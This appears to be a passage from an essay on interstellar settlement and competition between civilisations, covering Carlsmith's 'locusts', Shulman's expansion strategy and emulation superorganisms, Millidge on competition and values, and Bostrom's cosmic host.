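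The assumption fails if a rival will do something that the others cannot copy without destroying what they are competing for. Carlsmith's main example is a group of "locusts", who want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Even the paperclip machine wouldn't do that, since it would have nothing left to make paperclips from. An agreement would not help, because the locusts don't regard the burning as a loss.

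Ordinary scruples can also be a handicap. Carlsmith mentions agents who refuse to lie or steal, who have to protect fragile human bodies, or who stop to consider whether they are making a mistake. Some also work to ensure that their descendants share their values, while a group that doesn't care what its descendants want can redesign them more freely. He admits that he has chosen the most dangerous possible rival, and that actual competition may never produce a pure locust. But he sees a gradual pressure in that direction, because agents who come to value power and growth for their own sake may have an advantage over those who value them only as means.

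Carlsmith does not think a world of locusts would necessarily be worthless, because locusts would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and consciousness might come with that kind of intelligence. Still, he concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, such as a ban on creating locusts or limits on settling space. He finds such control frightening too, because it would carry much the same dangers as a singleton. It might also fail if a single ship escaped.

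How much one ship matters depends on whether settlers can defend what they hold, which was the last of Assadi's three conditions. One reply to Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and estimates that ignoring the locusts would therefore lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. These figures are guesses, because nobody has fought a war over space settlements or built the weapons it would involve. The replies also raise vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that might let a small group destroy everything from anywhere. If anyone could trigger it, defence would be useless and one dissenting group would decide the outcome for everyone the decay reached.

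### Expanding first and enjoying it later

The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that settlers with good aims would lose almost nothing to rivals who want only to expand. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations, the Eudaimonians and the expansionist Locusts, that begin to expand at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich and happy lives. Shulman advises them to expand nearly as fast as possible until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then to start creating the lives they value.

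Their ships would have to carry instructions to change course at the end. But a ship needs an enormous amount of stored information anyway, so a few more instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by a hundredth of a light year, or about four days at the speed of light. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

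In an endless universe, even this tiny difference would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. But our universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach, so the race has to end. Shulman adds that computers can compare several copies of the same instructions and correct errors, which makes them much better than animals at preventing mutations.

If burning galaxies gives the Locusts an extra 1 per cent of speed, the Eudaimonians have a much bigger problem. Over ten billion light years, they would fall a hundred million light years behind. Shulman answers that they should also burn resources early, whenever this gains them more than it uses up. If burning one galaxy would let a civilisation capture one and a half others, both sides would burn it. If it would bring in only half a galaxy, only the Locusts would burn it. They would gain half a galaxy of territory,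 but the Eudaimonians would keep a whole one to live in. Being outrun this way is tolerable as long as the Locusts can't come back and take what the Eudaimonians saved.

So Shulman and Carlsmith disagree less about values than about two questions that no one can answer from Earth today: how much speed burning a galaxy would add, and how easily settlers can keep what they have.

Shulman's plan also requires the Eudaimonians to keep to it for billions of years, when Dora and Evan could not keep to a plan for ten. The Eudaimonians might manage this by writing one goal into every ship, so that no later generation has to vote on it. But someone has to write that goal before the first launch, and the people most willing to wait for everyone to agree on it are unlikely to be the first to leave.

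### What competition might preserve

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, questions whether competition destroys good values. In a December 2025 talk, he pointed out that human values came out of fierce competition. Cooperative groups, like Huxley's orderly tribe, had an advantage, so evolution favoured affection and friendship, along with anger at cheats. Curiosity helped our ancestors learn. He therefore thinks many competing AI systems might develop values we would recognise.

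He also doubts that one type of competitor would replace all the others. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single type has taken over. When one type becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. If it operated among settlers, anything that could live off locusts would do well in a galaxy full of them, although it might be no nicer than they were.

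Critics who replied to the talk distinguished cooperation from what makes it worth having. Companies keep agreements and protect their reputations, but a world containing only companies would have nobody to enjoy the results. A true friend also values friendship for its own sake, whereas a partner who cooperates only for the benefits will stop when they end. And people's treatment of other animals suggests that cooperation among equals need not extend to the weak. Millidge largely accepted this, replying that competition can produce goodness but does not always do so, and that the cooperation might leave humans out.

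Millidge's own conditions for cooperation are a further reason to doubt his argument in the case of space. He thinks cooperative values develop when agents have roughly equal power, deal with one another repeatedly, remember who cheated and can communicate easily. Settlers within one star system could meet all these conditions, but those at Hanson's frontier would meet hardly any, because a colony that cheats its neighbour will have moved on before others hear of it and may never deal with that neighbour again. Millidge's argument therefore gives more reason to hope for cooperative values behind the frontier than among the settlers who decide how far and how fast it moves.

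### Could a whole galaxy be one agent?

If our descendants stayed united as they spread, there would be no rivals to race against. The speed of light makes this difficult.

| Distance | Time for a message | Time for a message and its reply |
|---|---|---|
| Across the Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 33 minutes |
| From the Sun to the nearest star | 4 years | 8 years |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 years | 200,000 years |

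According to Ord, one exchange of messages across the galaxy would take as long as humanity has existed. Wright and colleagues write that no ruler could hope to control colonies further away than light travels in a lifetime. Beyond that distance, they expect separate cultures that resemble one another only because of their common origin, a collection they call a supercivilisation. If anyone found a way to send messages faster than light, one culture might rule the whole galaxy.

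Slowness alone does not rule out agency, because List and Pettit's conditions don't require an agent to act quickly. In a billion years, settlements at opposite ends of the galaxy could exchange messages 5,000 times, which might be enough to plan a project such as moving stars closer together. But many problems need a faster response. If a colony 50,000 light years from the capital rebelled, the capital would hear of it 50,000 years later, and its ships would take at least another 50,000 years to arrive. Even if the rebels doubled their numbers only once every 10,000 years, there would be about a thousand times as many of them by then.

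Colonies could also act together without sending messages, by following a plan they had all started with. Two friends who lose each other in a crowd can both go to the station if they agreed to beforehand. To tell whether distant colonies were one agent, an observer could apply Dennett's test and ask whether a goal for the whole galaxy predicted anything that the colonies' separate goals did not. For example, it would predict more if colonies everywhere were saving energy for a project that benefited none of them locally. Predictions based on the shared goal would start to fail as the colonies' cultures drifted or as they met situations that the plan did not cover.

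Millidge draws a similar conclusion about minds. A single mind the size of the Earth's orbit could have only about one thought every few minutes. To settle another star, it would have to create an independent successor. How accurately it could pass on its goals would then limit the size of its realm, and if it expected a successor to become a rival, it might not send one.

Fear of its own colonies would give every united civilisation the same reason to stay at home. This would be a better version of the explanation that Hart rejected, but it still requires each civilisation to be united. A civilisation made up of many groups might have just as much to fear from its colonies, but the people who wanted to leave would not have to live with the consequences.

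### Minds that are regularly replaced

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a kind of group that might stay united for much longer. A whole brain emulation is a computer program that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Anyone with enough hardware could copy it as often as they liked. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each is willing to sacrifice itself for their shared aims.

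He explains how such a group could keep its values from changing. It saves an emulation in a particular state and tests its loyalty thoroughly, including by putting copies in staged situations. It then runs as many copies as it needs. Before their experiences can change what they care about, it deletes them and starts again with fresh copies of the same saved state. A government could use this method to staff an entire police force with officers who share the same unchanging goals. If it put such officers on every ship, they could enforce its rules in distant colonies without waiting for orders.

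A superorganism fits the definition of a group agent better than most nations do. Its members start with identical judgements, so majorities among them can't contradict one another as they did on the flood-wall committee, at least until the copies have had different experiences. But a trick that fooled one copy would also tend to fool them all, and an officer who is constantly replaced by an earlier self cannot learn much. After 50,000 years she would be guarding against weapons that nobody had imagined when her makers saved her. Shulman's method for longer tasks is to save a new version once the emulation has learned what it needs. Colonies many light years apart would have to do this separately, and each new version would be another chance for their values to diverge.

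Unity within a group does not make it peaceful towards others. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but only by losing 90 per cent of its own population in the retaliation. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but the members of a superorganism might regard it as routine, because the survivors could replace the dead with copies.

Shulman hopes that superorganisms could make peace by means that people don't have. Two of them could send joint inspection teams, with copies from both sides, into each other's territory. The inspectors could send only short public messages, and their makers would regularly return them to an earlier state, so they could report a broken treaty without carrying secrets home. With enough of these teams, many superorganisms could combine into a singleton. Shulman expects them to try this before they disperse into space,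 because it would not be feasible afterwards. Ships that left before the treaty would have no inspectors on board, so a group that opposed the treaty would have a strong reason to leave early.

### The cosmic host

Even if no single agent can govern a galaxy, separate civilisations might follow common rules. Bostrom explores this possibility in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He thinks there may well be a cosmic host, which he defines as one or more beings whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. These could be advanced civilisations elsewhere, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. He thinks the host's members may have developed norms for how civilisations should behave.

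Some of those members might be too far apart ever to exchange a message. Bostrom suggests that they could still coordinate if they could work out how the others think. Suppose two distant civilisations each have some weaker neighbours, and each would like the other to treat its neighbours well. If they reason in the same way, each can expect the other to reach the same decision, so both have some reason to choose kindness. This is related to team reasoning, but it depends even more on assurance, since neither side can ever check what the other did.

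Here the unit is a whole civilisation, treated as a party to an agreement rather than the ruler of everything. Humanity would be a newcomer and probably one of the weakest members. Bostrom argues that we may have moral and prudential reasons to respect the host's norms and to build AI systems that do so too. Insisting that human values prevail everywhere could be arrogant, and also unwise if the host can reward or punish us. He recommends humility, and expects that a superintelligent machine would be better than we are at finding out what the norms require.

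All of this is very speculative. Nobody knows whether there is a host, and its members might want incompatible things. Huxley's point about lichens applies here too, since a norm is not good merely because the most powerful civilisations follow it. If the host approved of cruelty, it might be prudent for a weak civilisation to keep quiet about its objections, but it would have no moral reason to join in. It could depart from the norm within its own territory, but it would be far too weak to change the norm for everyone.

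The uniformity objection also applies to agreements with other civilisations, because humanity would have to control everyone who could break them. Suppose the norms forbid anyone to release locusts, almost everybody on Earth agrees, and one group launches them anyway. The other members of the host would then have to decide whether humanity had broken the rule or only that group had, and from a thousand light years away they might not be able to tell.
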